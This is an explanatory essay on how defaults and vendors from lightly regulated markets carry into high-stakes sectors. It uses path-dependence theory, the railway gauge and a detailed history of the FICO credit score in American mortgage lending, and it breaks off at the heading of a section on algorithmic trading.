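# How practices from lightly regulated AI deployments carry into high-stakes sectors

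## What carry-over means and how to test for it

Automated tools are often adopted first in markets where firms can use them without anyone's permission. Banks, insurers, hospitals and airlines tend to adopt them later, because a public authority supervises them and their mistakes can ruin or kill people. One claim is that early use in lightly regulated markets sets defaults, vendor stacks and expectations that regulated sectors later inherit. On this view, a hospital that buys an AI product is partly adopting decisions made years earlier for call centres or online shops. The claim is plausible, but it is also easy to believe on weak evidence, because anything one sector uses after another can look inherited.

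A lightly regulated setting is a market where a firm can use a tool without prior approval, validation or continuing supervision. Light regulation is a matter of degree. A shop that puts a chatbot on its website must still obey consumer law, but no official inspects the chatbot first. A high-stakes sector is one where errors can cause serious harm and a public authority supervises firms or products. Carry-over occurs when a practice from a lightly regulated setting survives in a high-stakes sector that later adopts it.

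A default is the setting, threshold, data flow or contract term that applies unless someone changes it. For example, a new phone might copy every photo to the manufacturer's servers, and many owners never open the menu where they could turn this off.

The vendor stack is the set of suppliers and connected products that a deployment depends on. For an AI product, these are typically the model, the cloud service that runs it, the connectors to other software, and the data. A restaurant's online booking page, for example, depends on one company's payment service and another company's calendar, and replacing either can break the page. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes how such dependence could arise in organisations that let AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps) write their software. Proprietary interfaces, adapted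 work processes and staff skills specific to one platform all raise the cost of leaving it. The account is conceptual and does not estimate that cost.

An expectation is what users, managers and officials have come to regard as normal speed, price, accuracy or oversight. People who are used to next-day delivery find four days slow, although four days was once acceptable. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) counts this among the reasons why a technology becomes hard to change, since change is resisted by users who have built social practices around the technology, in addition to costing money. Expectations are also the hardest of these things to document, because they are not written into contracts.

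### Five channels

The simplest channel is selling the same product in another sector. For example, a firm that wrote appointment software for hair salons might sell it to dental clinics, perhaps changing little besides the price. In other cases, the product is new but reuses the old product's data source or technical standard, so it keeps a choice someone made for the old product.

Staff also bring habits from earlier jobs. The best-documented example predates computing. The British engineer George Stephenson had worked with a horse-drawn coal tramway near Newcastle whose rails lay 4 feet 8½ inches apart. When he built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, he kept that gauge, as the economic historian Puffert recounts in *Path Dependence*. He did not work out what width would suit a passenger railway with locomotives. More than half of the world's railway routes now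 use that gauge.

Legislators can write an existing practice into law, as they did with the same gauge. The *Railway Regulation (Gauge) Act, 1846*, in the Irish Statute Book, made it unlawful, with some exceptions, to build a passenger railway in Great Britain on any other gauge, but allowed the upkeep of existing lines that used one. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, treats the Act as a political decision that steered a whole industry. Puffert's history suggests that Parliament had a smaller role and largely confirmed what builders were already doing, because the gauge had been the most common one since the late 1820s. The same Act prescribed 5 feet 3 inches for Ireland, so a legislature can evidently also set a different practice for a neighbouring territory.

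The fifth channel is a large buyer that requires anyone who wants to sell to it to use a particular tool. The FICO credit score became standard in much of the American mortgage market this way.

These channels leave different evidence, and some are easier to avoid than others. A single hospital can decline to buy a resold product. Statutes and buyers' rules are harder to avoid, because statutes are binding and a lender that ignores its largest buyer's rules loses that buyer.

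### Path dependence, lock-in and the objection to them

Economists call outcomes like the railway gauge path dependent, meaning that they depend on the order of earlier choices and not only on the merits of the options. Puffert, following the economist Paul David, gives three conditions that produce path dependence. First, the parts of a system have to fit each other, as wheels have to fit rails. Second, users gain when others use the same thing. Third, people have put money or training into it that they cannot easily recover. Rails and wheels wear out at different times, so each replacement has to match the equipment still in use, and a gauge can stay in use after all the original equipment has been replaced.

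Economists call the gain from common use increasing returns. Each adoption makes a technology more valuable to the next adopter, because the supplier learns or because the network grows. Arthur (1989) modelled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the customers prefer A and half prefer B. In the numerical version that Puffert sets out, a customer's favourite is worth 10 at the start and the other technology 8, and each technology gains 1 for every ten customers who have already chosen it. While the two are close, everyone takes their favourite. Once A leads by more than 20 customers, B gets no new customers, because even those who prefer B do better with A (8 plus A's bonus exceeds 10 plus B's).

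An earlier working paper, Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the mathematics. The gap between the two customer counts moves as a random walk, up or down by one with each arrival, between two absorbing barriers. When the gap reaches either barrier it never comes back. Under diminishing returns the barriers reflect instead, and the two technologies go on sharing the market. So with increasing returns an observer who knows every customer's preferences still cannot say in advance which technology will win, because the answer depends on who happened to arrive early. The result is lock-in, a state in which switching costs keep a product in place although an alternative may be better. (In the model the "cost" of switching is the bonus that a customer gives up by leaving the crowd.)

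Arthur assumes that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices strategically, and that customers do not think about what later customers will do. Neither assumption holds for commercial software.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices persist but doubt that markets stay stuck with avoidable mistakes. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm. In the second, it turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. Only in the third is the outcome "remediable", meaning that a better arrangement was feasible and somebody knew, or could have found out, that it was better. They found no convincing documentation of a market that had sustained an error of this third kind.

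Their reasoning starts from another of Arthur's tables, in which A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Customers who look only at today's value all choose A, although B is worth more once adoptions pass thirty. Liebowitz and Margolis ask why B's owner would do nothing about this. Over 100 adopters, the values in the table total 1,450 for A and 1,750 for B. (They print 2,090 for B, apparently because they counted one step too many.) B's owner can therefore afford to pay early customers to adopt it and recover the money from later ones.

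Puffert replies that people rarely have the table in front of them. He also gives the example of the small coal wagons that ran on British railways until the middle of the twentieth century. He cites estimates that larger modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent. The collieries and other owners kept the old wagons, partly because regulation entitled them to carriage at set rates or to compensation, and partly because the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The wagons were replaced only after the state had nationalised the coal and railway industries. Puffert still hesitates to call the error remediable, because nobody has worked out whether the gains would have covered the cost of changing the institutions earlier.

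Harmful lock-in is thus possible in theory, but there is little evidence of it in practice, and the burden of proof is on anyone who alleges it. Carry-over is a weaker claim because it does not require harm. The railway gauge carried over whether or not it did much damage, and engineers today who would prefer a broader track do not think conversion is worth the money. There is reason to expect Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy to work less well in hospitals and banks than in the market for video recorders, because it relies on those who would gain from a better product being willing to pay for it. A patient or loan applicant suffers from the errors of a tool that somebody else bought and has no obvious way to pay for a better one. However, regulated sectors have an authority that can order everyone to switch together, which ordinary markets lack.

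The authority may also fail to act in time, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change early on, when too little is known about its harms to justify controls. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that continuous deployment of AI in high-stakes sectors makes the dilemma worse, since people may recognise the consequences only after significant harm.

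Collingridge still saw ways to control technology. The remedies that Genus and Stirling list from his work include keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment before it becomes difficult to reverse. *Social Control of Technological Risks* goes further, arguing that the record since his day refutes the most pessimistic reading. Many new technologies cause harm through old mechanisms, such as known pollutants, which regulators can recognise early. The risks in civil aviation are harder to calculate, but they are confined to a limited number of standardised systems that competent organisations operate, so precaution can become routine. The article counts diffuse and loosely defined capabilities among the hard cases, and general-purpose AI seems to be one of them.

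### A worked example

Earlier customers in other sectors can determine which product a later sector chooses. Suppose a hospital can buy either a general product, already sold to many kinds of offices, or one that a small firm built for hospitals. The purpose-built product is worth 10 to the hospital. The general product is worth 6 + 0.02n, where n is the number of customers it already has. Its value rises with n because the supplier has fixed more faults and more other software connects to it. The two products are worth the same at n = 200, and above that the hospital does better with the general product.

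Suppose the health regulator now requires audit logs and stricter access controls. The general product then needs a retrofit, meaning changes or added controls that make a product built for other uses meet a sector's rules. If the retrofit costs the hospital 3, the condition becomes 3 + 0.02n = 10, and the crossing point moves to n = 350.

| Existing customers (n) | General product | General product after retrofit | Purpose-built product |
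|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 300 | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| 350 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| 500 | 16 | 13 | 10 |

The rule changes the hospital's choice only if it takes effect while n is between 200 and 350. Below 200, the hospital would choose the purpose-built product even without the rule, and above 350 it chooses the general one despite the rule. Every additional hundred customers add 2 to the general product's value, so the longer a regulator waits, the more expensive a requirement must be to have the same effect, which illustrates Collingridge's dilemma. The customers counted in n need not be hospitals, so n can pass 350 before any hospital considers buying either product.

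At n = 500, the hospital is better off with the general product, which is worth 13 to it, than with the purpose-built one, which is worth 10. A loss can arise only if the purpose-built product can also improve. Suppose its value rises by 0.06 for each hospital that uses it, and there are 200 hospitals. The first to choose compares 13 with 10 and takes the general product, and all the others do the same. The general product then has 700 customers and a value of 17. If all 200 hospitals had chosen the purpose-built product instead, it would have been worth 22 to each of them.

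Liebowitz and Margolis would point out that the small firm can prevent this by making up the gap itself. The gap starts at 3 and closes with the fiftieth hospital, so the total is about 75, and the next 150 hospitals could repay that several times over. The objection is a good one if the firm knows these numbers and can find an investor who believes them, but otherwise the hospitals end up with 17.

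### Five tests and three rival explanations

The example assumes that carry-over occurs. In real cases, a practice may appear in a lightly regulated deployment and later in a high-stakes sector without having carried over from one to the other. Five tests help to distinguish the two possibilities.

1. Earlier use: the practice existed in a lightly regulated setting before the high-stakes sector took it up, and there are dated records of both.
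2. Traceable transfer: there is evidence that it travelled through at least one of the five channels, for example a contract, a file format, an engineer's career, a statute or a purchasing rule.
3. A feature that outlived its reason: some detail made sense where the practice began and has lost that justification where it is now.
4. A feasible alternative: when the sector chose, it could have bought or built something else at a cost it could bear.
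5. Failure of rival explanations: the facts do not fit equally well with a story in which the early market played no part.

The railway gauge does well on all of these tests, better than most cases in computing will. The coal tramway came first, and Stephenson carried its gauge over to the railways. The width had suited horse-drawn carts, whereas engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge for railways. An alternative was available, because the rival team for the Liverpool and Manchester contract proposed 5 feet 6 inches.

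Test 3 probably deserves the most weight. A sector that copies a tool for its merits has reason to drop the parts it does not need, so a useless leftover is hard to explain without the history. Test 4 requires only that another choice was possible, which is a lower standard than Liebowitz and Margolis set. Showing that the actual choice was a harmful mistake also requires evidence that the alternative was better after all the costs of adopting it, and that people could have known this.

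The most common rival explanation is that the tool was simply better. Liebowitz and Margolis explain the home video market this way. Sony released its Betamax recorder in 1975. The competing VHS format reached American shops only in 1977, but it had a larger cassette and a longer playing time, and by the middle of 1979 it was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States.

In the hospital example, a general product worth 14 with no customers would win even after the retrofit, so its popularity in offices would not explain the win. Intermediate cases are harder to classify. At n = 500, the general product is better for the hospital, but it became better through its earlier customers. It was both better and first, so the useful question is how much of its advantage would remain without the early market.

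A second rival explanation is that the regulated sector used the practice first or wrote its own requirements, as aviation did for certifying aircraft software. Comparing when each sector began using the practice, rather than the dates of press releases, usually settles this.

Alternatively, both sectors may have responded to the same cause. If computing becomes cheap, shops and banks may both start to automate, with shops starting a little sooner because they have less paperwork. The banks would have automated even without the shops, so the shops' earlier use is not evidence of carry-over. Only a traceable transfer or a leftover feature can distinguish carry-over from a shared cause. It helps to look for a country or a group of firms where the early market was missing. *The Missing Link Between the Theory and Empirics of Path Dependence* (2010) recommends counterfactual comparisons of this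 sort, together with experiments and simulations, over historical case studies of processes that researchers already assume are path dependent.

Even careful use of the five tests cannot show how common carry-over is if the cases were picked because it happened. The political scientist Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, retested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and the conclusions changed each time. Well-known examples of inherited technology have the same defect, because people remember the gauge that spread and forget the products that banks or hospitals looked at and refused. A contrary case such as aircraft software shows that a sector can avoid inheriting practices, but not how often this happens. To estimate how common carry-over is, a researcher would have to list the tools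 on sale in some lightly regulated market in a given year, before knowing what became of them, and then follow every one.

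## Credit scoring: from loan offices to the mortgage market

A credit score is a number that ranks borrowers by how likely they are to repay. American mortgage lenders have relied on one brand of score, FICO, since the mid-1990s. Fair, Isaac & Company, which makes it, developed its method almost forty years earlier for a chain of small loan offices.

### The first scorecards

William Fair and Earl Isaac founded their firm in California in 1956. They were operations researchers, who apply mathematics to practical decisions, and they wanted to sell businesses working systems instead of advice. According to Poon's *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (2007), a history that draws on interviews with former staff, they wrote to fifty of the country's largest consumer lenders about a statistical way of choosing customers. Only American Investment answered. It was a finance company in St.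 Louis, Missouri, which made loans but did not take deposits. By 1958 it was using what Poon calls the first commercially produced scorecards in the world, and by 1960 Fair, Isaac had extended the system to the company's 800 offices.

The scorecard was a printed card. A clerk asked the applicant each question, found the answer in a table and wrote down the points next to it. The clerk then added up the points, and anyone who scored above the cutoff management had chosen could have the loan.

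Making the card was harder than using it. Fair, Isaac's analysts travelled to loan offices and photographed old files page by page. From each file they needed the customer's details at the time of application and the outcome of the loan. Women working at home for a few cents a file turned the handwriting into numerical codes. The analysts also had to decide what counted as a bad loan, because some lenders wrote off a customer after one missed payment and others after three months without any. A custom scorecard cost roughly $32,000, and Fair, Isaac insisted that it was valid only for the lender whose files were used to build it. The firm later gave up that principle, which it had to do before the mortgage market could adopt its score.

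Clerks in small-town offices added the points because they had no calculators and could manage a column of additions but not a string of multiplications. One of Poon's interviewees, an analyst who joined the firm in the early 1980s, found it ironic that the most sophisticated credit decisions still rest on a form of model devised for a small finance company. He had not been there himself and was repeating company lore. Fair, Isaac was also not alone in working on credit scoring. The economist David Durand had published a statistical study of loan applicants in 1941, and the mail-order firm Spiegel reportedly had its own manual scoring in the 1950s. Poon credits Fair, Isaac more narrowly with leading American lenders to score people in much the same way.

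### Why the points add up

Addition works here because adding the logarithms of two numbers is equivalent to multiplying the numbers. Suppose that among applicants who rent their home and have recently changed jobs, the odds of repayment are 10 to 1, meaning that ten repay for every one who defaults. Suppose also that owning a home doubles the odds and that five years in the same job multiplies them by 1.5. If the two effects do not overlap, a homeowner with five years in the same job has odds 2 × 1.5 = 3 times as good, or 30 to 1.

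To spare the clerk the multiplication, the designer converts every factor into points beforehand. On a scale where 20 points double the odds, the rule is

points = 20 × log₂(odds factor).

| Characteristic | Odds factor | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | 2 | 20 |
| Five years in the same job | 1.5 | 11.7 |
| Both | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 20 + 11.7 = 31.7 |

If a score of 100 means odds of 10 to 1, the homeowner with the steady job scores 131.7, or 30 to 1. The expected share of defaulters falls from one in 11 (about 9.1 percent) to one in 31 (about 3.2 percent). On a printed card, 11.7 would become 12. The total of 32 points would then multiply the odds by 3.03 instead of 3, so the clerk could work in whole numbers with almost no loss of accuracy.

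Scores still work this way. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), developers typically estimate a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts the logarithm of the odds. They then assign points to each answer, and the score is the sum. They estimate all the weights together because characteristics overlap. If homeowners also tend to stay in their jobs, giving full points for both would count the same thing twice. Developers also split borrowers into groups with separate scorecards. Classic FICO, the version the mortgage market uses, has ten scorecards.

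The analyst was right that the form survived, but it is a poor example of a leftover, because a different and good reason has replaced the original one. Logistic regression produces terms that add, and statisticians would probably have settled on it even if every clerk in 1958 had owned a calculator.

### Banks, Regulation B and the bureau score

The Federal Reserve Board reported to Congress that most of the largest American banks, finance companies and credit card issuers were scoring applicants by the end of the 1970s. Many of them built models from their own records, sometimes with consultants. Fair, Isaac had little competition for about twenty years and, according to Poon, had supplied nearly every important lender. Direct selling is therefore the most likely way scoring spread from loan offices to banks, though lenders that developed their own systems may not have needed an example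 to follow.

Federal law caught up with scoring after lenders had started to use it. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating on grounds such as sex and, after later amendments, race and age. The rules that implement the Act, the Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003) in their present form, define a category of "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring systems. A system has to meet four conditions to qualify:

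- The data come from a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
- The developer's purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, such as keeping losses down.
- The developer uses accepted statistical methods to build and validate the system.
- The lender revalidates the system periodically and adjusts it when its predictions get worse.

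Lenders may still evaluate applicants in ways that do not meet this standard, but those methods count as "judgmental" and cannot give points for age. Braunstein (2010), the Federal Reserve's head of consumer affairs, explained in testimony to Congress titled *Credit scoring* that a lender with a qualifying system may treat age as a predictive factor, while a lender with a judgmental one may consider it only indirectly, for example to make sense of a young applicant's short work history. No lender may score race, religion, national origin or sex under either kind of system. Few lenders score age, so the standard binds few of them directly. Braunstein added that examiners also use it as a benchmark when they inspect scoring systems that ignore age.

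Regulation B also allows a lender to obtain a scoring system from someone else. A lender with too little experience of its own to validate the system may start using it and validate it once it has enough. This provision suits firms that sell scores, and it lets a regulated lender begin with a tool built on data about other firms' customers. The four conditions describe fairly well what Fair, Isaac's analysts had been doing with their good and bad files. The likeness suggests, but does not prove, that officials wrote the industry's practice into law.

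Meanwhile, Fair, Isaac was moving away from custom scorecards. In the late 1970s the firm began to build scorecards using only records from credit bureaus, which collect borrowers' payment records from many lenders and sell them as reports. These scorecards let banks choose people for credit card offers before they had applied for anything. At first each bank still had its own model. Then clients asked for a generic one, and the firm reluctantly agreed to build it from a sample of each bureau's files.

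With the general-purpose FICO score, usually dated to 1989, lenders bought a number about a person instead of a scorecard or the use of one. A credit bureau calculated the number on request. By 1991 Fair, Isaac had agreements with all three national bureaus. The bureaus' models differed because their data did, but the firm scaled them so that a given score indicated the same risk at every bureau. A lender could therefore change bureaus without changing its cutoffs. The bureaus were reluctant to take part, and one, TRW, tried to back out at the last minute but gave in after large lenders threatened to take their business elsewhere.

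A competitor, Management Decision Systems, entered this market before Fair, Isaac, introducing the MDS score for predicting bankruptcy in 1987. The FICO score stood out because it was available at every bureau. It left out income and occupation, which bureaus found too expensive to collect and keep current. A card issuer mailing out a million offers could accept this omission, and a mortgage lender checks the borrower's income anyway.

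### The letter of July 1995

Most American mortgage lenders sell many of their loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress chartered to keep money flowing into housing. The enterprises, as officials call them, bundle the loans into securities and guarantee the payments to investors. In 1995 private shareholders owned them, but their charters gave them public duties. Neither lends directly to homebuyers, but a lender that hopes to sell them a loan has to make it according to their rules.

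Those rules used to fill thick books, which lenders interpreted differently. One lender's A-minus borrower looked like another's B, and investors could not tell them apart. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) traces how the FICO score replaced this system, an outcome Fair, Isaac had not planned.

In the early 1990s the firm hired people from the mortgage industry to develop a score for home loans. The obvious data source was the special credit report that mortgage lenders already used, which merged records from several bureaus with checks on employment and income. But brokers, who earned a commission when a loan went through, could "cleanse" a file during the reporting process by correcting entries that they said were wrong. The enterprises knew this and would not buy loans scored on such reports, so the plan failed.

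Poon reconstructs that failure from interviews with two former Fair, Isaac specialists. The purpose-built product failed before any contest over which score better predicted mortgage defaults, because interested parties could tamper with its data. A bureau calculated the general-purpose score from records that no broker could edit on the way.

The enterprises were trying to automate their own judgments at the same time. Several projects, particularly at Fannie Mae, trained programs to reproduce the decisions of human underwriters, who decide whether a loan is acceptable. People then called these programs artificial intelligence. They were fast and consistent, but they copied the underwriters instead of predicting who would default. By the mid-1990s, statistical models of default had largely replaced them, and only the enterprises had enough old mortgage records to build a full model. Freddie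 Mac opened its underwriting software, Loan Prospector, to all its lenders in February 1995.

A full mortgage model covers the property, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and the borrower's income and credit history. For the credit history, Freddie Mac used a ready-made score, although it could have searched the bureaus' raw records for whatever best predicted mortgage default. Poon could not establish why, and Freddie Mac apparently did not tell even Fair, Isaac, which would have preferred to sell Freddie Mac something new.

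The company learned of the decision from an industry letter dated 11 July 1995, just as the lenders did. Freddie Mac set a FICO score of 660 as the approximate threshold for a prime loan, one of the quality it wanted to buy. It intended the minimum to be flexible, so strength elsewhere in the application could make up for a lower score. Freddie Mac later told a Senate committee that borrowers with scores under 620 had been 18 times more likely to enter foreclosure than those above 660. That is strong evidence that a score from consumer lending could sort mortgage borrowers by risk. However, the figure leaves out borrowers between 620 and 660 and does not compare FICO with anything Freddie Mac might have built from the raw data.

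Fannie Mae adopted the same threshold in October. Industry insiders told Poon that it had little choice, because lenders were offering it loans that met its old rules but that Freddie Mac had already rejected. If they were right, Freddie Mac's decision largely forced Fannie Mae's, since without scores Fannie Mae would have kept buying risky loans that its competitor could identify and refuse.

Software made the letter's advice routine, which the letter alone might not have done. Lenders now entered applications into Loan Prospector or Fannie Mae's equivalent, Desktop Underwriter, and both programs required the score. Outside the programs, underwriters and investors soon treated 660 as the line between prime and subprime lending, although it had started as a soft minimum in a model that weighed many other factors.

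Both enterprises originally recommended the MDS bankruptcy score alongside FICO, as the Federal Reserve Board confirms. Poon suggests that the MDS score dropped out because bankruptcy is a narrower outcome than default and because fewer bureaus sold the score. Fannie Mae replaced FICO scores with raw bureau data in its own risk model around 2000, when politicians objected that nobody outside the company could see how the scores worked. Lenders still had to submit a FICO score with every application. Poon attributes this to investors' need for a common measure to compare Fannie Mae's securities with others, whether or not the score had played any part in approving the loans.

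### The dispute over 620

The lower number in Freddie Mac's comparison, 620, later became central to an argument about the financial crisis. Freddie Mac's guidance asked lenders for a basic review of a borrower's credit above 660, a fuller one between 620 and 660, and a particularly cautious one below 620. Years afterwards, economists noticed that defaults jumped at 620 instead of falling smoothly as scores rose, so borrowers just above the line defaulted more often than those just below it. Because borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 hardly differ, lenders must have been treating them differently.

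In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010), Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig attributed the difference to securitisation, the bundling of loans into securities for investors. They studied more than a million subprime home purchase loans from 2001 to 2006, all of which lenders had sold to private investors. They compared loans on either side of the 620 cutoff, assuming that nothing else changes abruptly there, and concentrated on loans with little documentation of income, where a lender's own checks matter most. More than twice as many of these loans had scores just above 620 as just below it, and those above defaulted about 10 to 25 percent more often. They found no such jump at 620 for fully documented loans.

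They argue that investors had adopted 620 as a rule of thumb. A lender who expected to sell a loan easily had little reason to check what the score left out, such as whether the borrower's job was secure. Below 620, the lender might be stuck with the loan and so took more care. The economists also looked at Georgia and New Jersey, where laws against predatory lending temporarily made loans harder to securitise. The differences at 620 shrank while the strict versions of the laws were in force and returned after the legislatures relaxed them.

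Bubb and Kaufman offered another reading in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2014). In their model, investigating an applicant costs a lender a fixed amount, and is more often worth the expense when the applicant's score is low. The lender therefore picks a cutoff score and investigates everyone below it. They argue that lenders took their cutoffs from Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's guidelines.

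A made-up example shows why this produces the same pattern. Take 1,000 applicants with a score of 619 and 1,000 with 620, and suppose 100 in each group would default. The lender investigates only those with 619 and rejects 200 of them, including 60 who would have defaulted. It makes 800 loans at 619, of which 40, or 5 percent, default. At 620 it makes all 1,000 loans, and 10 percent default. Both the number of loans and the default rate jump at the cutoff, even though the example involves no investors.

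The two theories have different implications for the share of loans that lenders sell. If easier selling caused the laxity, that share should rise sharply at 620. Keys and his co-authors could not measure it directly because their records contained only sold loans. Bubb and Kaufman used records that also covered loans lenders had kept. They looked in particular at "jumbo" loans, which are too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. The limit for an ordinary single-family home was $417,000 in 2006 and 2007. Among jumbo loans, they found jumps at 620 in lending and defaults, but no corresponding jump in the share securitised.

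That finding is strong evidence against using the 620 jump to measure the effect of securitisation. The evidence from Georgia and New Jersey is harder to reconcile with Bubb and Kaufman's account, since Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's guidelines did not change with those states' laws. Securitisation may well also have made lenders careless at all scores, and a comparison around one cutoff would miss that.

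There is much less disagreement about where the number came from. Keys and his co-authors also trace 620 to the enterprises' guidance, though they differ from Bubb and Kaufman over whether investors or lenders turned it into a rule. Either way, people applied the enterprises' threshold to loans that the enterprises did not buy and, in the case of jumbo loans, could not have bought. The default carried over in the opposite direction from the usual claim, starting with two federally chartered buyers and spreading to a private market with looser rules, where the enterprises had never tested whether 620 was a sensible cutoff.

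### Replacing Classic FICO

The enterprises' recommendation later became a requirement. A fact sheet from their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA, 2022), stated that the enterprises had required Classic FICO for nearly 20 years. That would place the start of the formal requirement in the early 2000s, some years after the letter.

The mortgage market kept using Classic FICO even as companies introduced scores they said were better. Fair, Isaac released a new generation in 2001 and reported that it substantially outperformed the classic version in tests. The three credit bureaus then set up a joint company to sell a competing score, VantageScore.

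The enterprises and their regulator began working to replace Classic FICO in 2014. Progress was slow, as the chronology in FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026) shows. Congress passed a law in 2018 that required a process for validating newer scores. In October 2022 the agency approved two of them, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T, and planned to make lenders deliver both with every loan by the end of 2025. It withdrew that date in January 2025 because the industry objected. In July 2025 it decided to let lenders choose between VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO instead. The enterprises accepted the first VantageScore loans from a limited group of lenders in spring 2026 and opened the score to all approved lenders on 9 September 2026.

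Some of the delay was technical. Both new scores use trended data, which show how a borrower's balances have changed over time, whereas Classic FICO uses a single snapshot. The bureaus have reliable trended data only from April 2013, so the enterprises could hardly have tested such scores on their loans much earlier. Investors and lenders also wanted to see how the scores would have performed in the past, and the enterprises published that history only in July 2024 for VantageScore and July 2026 for FICO 10T. But the snapshot-based improvements that Fair, Isaac was selling in 2001 required none of this.

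Lenders took up the alternative quickly once they could. Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* reports that 37 percent of the conventional applications created in Desktop Underwriter in September 2026 included a VantageScore 4.0 score. That overstates how often lenders relied on it, since an application can also include a FICO score. *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that Pennymac, a large mortgage company, requires both scores for the VantageScore loans it buys from other lenders. The figure for finished loans is lower. *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026) cites VantageScore's own data, which put its share of the mortgages securitised in October at more than 20 percent, up from 5 percent in September. The share is clearly rising, but the exact pace is uncertain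 because the September figure is oddly low next to the share of more than 9 percent that Bolivar gives for the pilot that had just ended.

On 24 November 2026 the regulator announced a pilot of FICO 10T for December 2027, a limited rollout for April 2028 and general availability for September 2028, when it intends to retire Classic FICO (Baynes, 2026, *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*). The agency described these dates as targets that may change (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*), and the history of the earlier targets suggests taking that caveat seriously. If the agency meets the current targets, replacing the score will have taken fourteen years.

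This is a fair example of lock-in. The usual remedy was available, because one regulator could direct both buyers and the buyers could direct everyone else, but it still had to wait for lenders, insurers, investors and software suppliers to rebuild whatever depended on the old number. *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules* (Once, 2026) cites a man with 44 years in the industry who thinks VantageScore still has a long way to go before it becomes standard. The arrangement also left lenders with only one supplier. Bill Pulte, who heads the regulator, claims that FICO raised its price per score by 1,800 percent after 2020. He is campaigning against the company, so the figure should be treated with some caution, but a seller is in a good position to raise prices when every customer must buy its product.

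Parts of Classic FICO will outlast the score itself. The first VantageScore ran from 501 to 990, but version 4.0 runs from 300 to 850, like Classic FICO. A newcomer has an obvious reason to copy a scale that every lender already knows. Since October 2026, the enterprises have also used one fee table for both scores. Until then, Bolivar notes, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee.

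However, equal FICO and VantageScore numbers do not always indicate equal risk. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage described customers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Under the old rule, such a customer would have paid the fee for a score of 688, and now pays the fee for 708. Lenders presumably prefer to cite cases like these, and VantageScore may rate borrowers with long credit histories lower. But lenders may choose which score to use for each loan. If they order both and use the higher one, the enterprises will charge too little for the risk unless they adjust the fee table. Fannie Mae faced a similar problem in 1995, when lenders could choose which enterprise saw which loans.

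### Applying the five tests

Credit scoring meets the test of earlier use. Finance companies had scorecards in 1958, most large banks had scoring by the end of the 1970s, card issuers had the bureau score by about 1990, and the mortgage enterprises adopted it in 1995. It is less clear whether the early setting was lightly regulated. Finance companies operated under state loan laws, which generally required a licence and limited what a lender could charge. Those laws governed the loan more than how lenders chose borrowers, and nothing in Poon's account suggests that an official had to approve a scorecard before clerks could use it. By 1995 the regulatory contrast with the mortgage market had narrowed, because the score then came from a card market where supervised banks were major customers and Regulation B already applied.

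Evidence of transfer is better here than in almost any other case. It includes a dated letter, a threshold, two pieces of software and a product that carries its maker's name. The score spread through the mortgage industry because a quasi-public buyer recommended it, built it into software and later made it compulsory, not because loan officers had grown used to it in card lending. Early use in consumer credit explains why a cheap, uniform score was available in 1995, but not why thousands of mortgage lenders all adopted the same one. Without two dominant buyers, they might well have chosen several.

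The additive scorecard is a weak candidate for a feature that outlived its reason, because logistic regression gave addition a new justification. Fannie Mae's continued demand for scores that its model no longer used is a more interesting case, but investors apparently still wanted them. The best candidate is the classic FICO score. Fair, Isaac designed it when bureaus could supply only a snapshot of a borrower's accounts, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept requiring it for years after the firm had better versions for sale and the bureaus had better data. The regulator now describes the newer scores as more predictive. But no source cited here, including the regulator, has worked out how much the delay added to bad loans or refusals of borrowers. That evidence would be needed to show a harmful mistake of the kind that Liebowitz and Margolis doubt is common.

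Freddie Mac had feasible alternatives in 1995. It could have used raw bureau data, as Fannie Mae did a few years later. A mortgage-specific score was less feasible than it sounds, because the reports it depended on were open to manipulation.

Earlier lending practices explain only part of how credit scoring came to mortgages. The enterprises inherited one component of their mortgage models and built the rest themselves from their own loan records. Cheap computing would have brought statistical scoring to mortgages even if loan offices had never used it. The FICO score also had its own merits, since it predicted foreclosure and brokers could not edit it. But some of its advantages came from its earlier market. It was available at all three bureaus on a common scale because card issuers had pressed the bureaus to carry it. A score designed only for mortgages would have had to secure the bureaus'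 agreement before any large lender had asked for it.

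## Algorithmic trading: from alternative venues to the main exchanges

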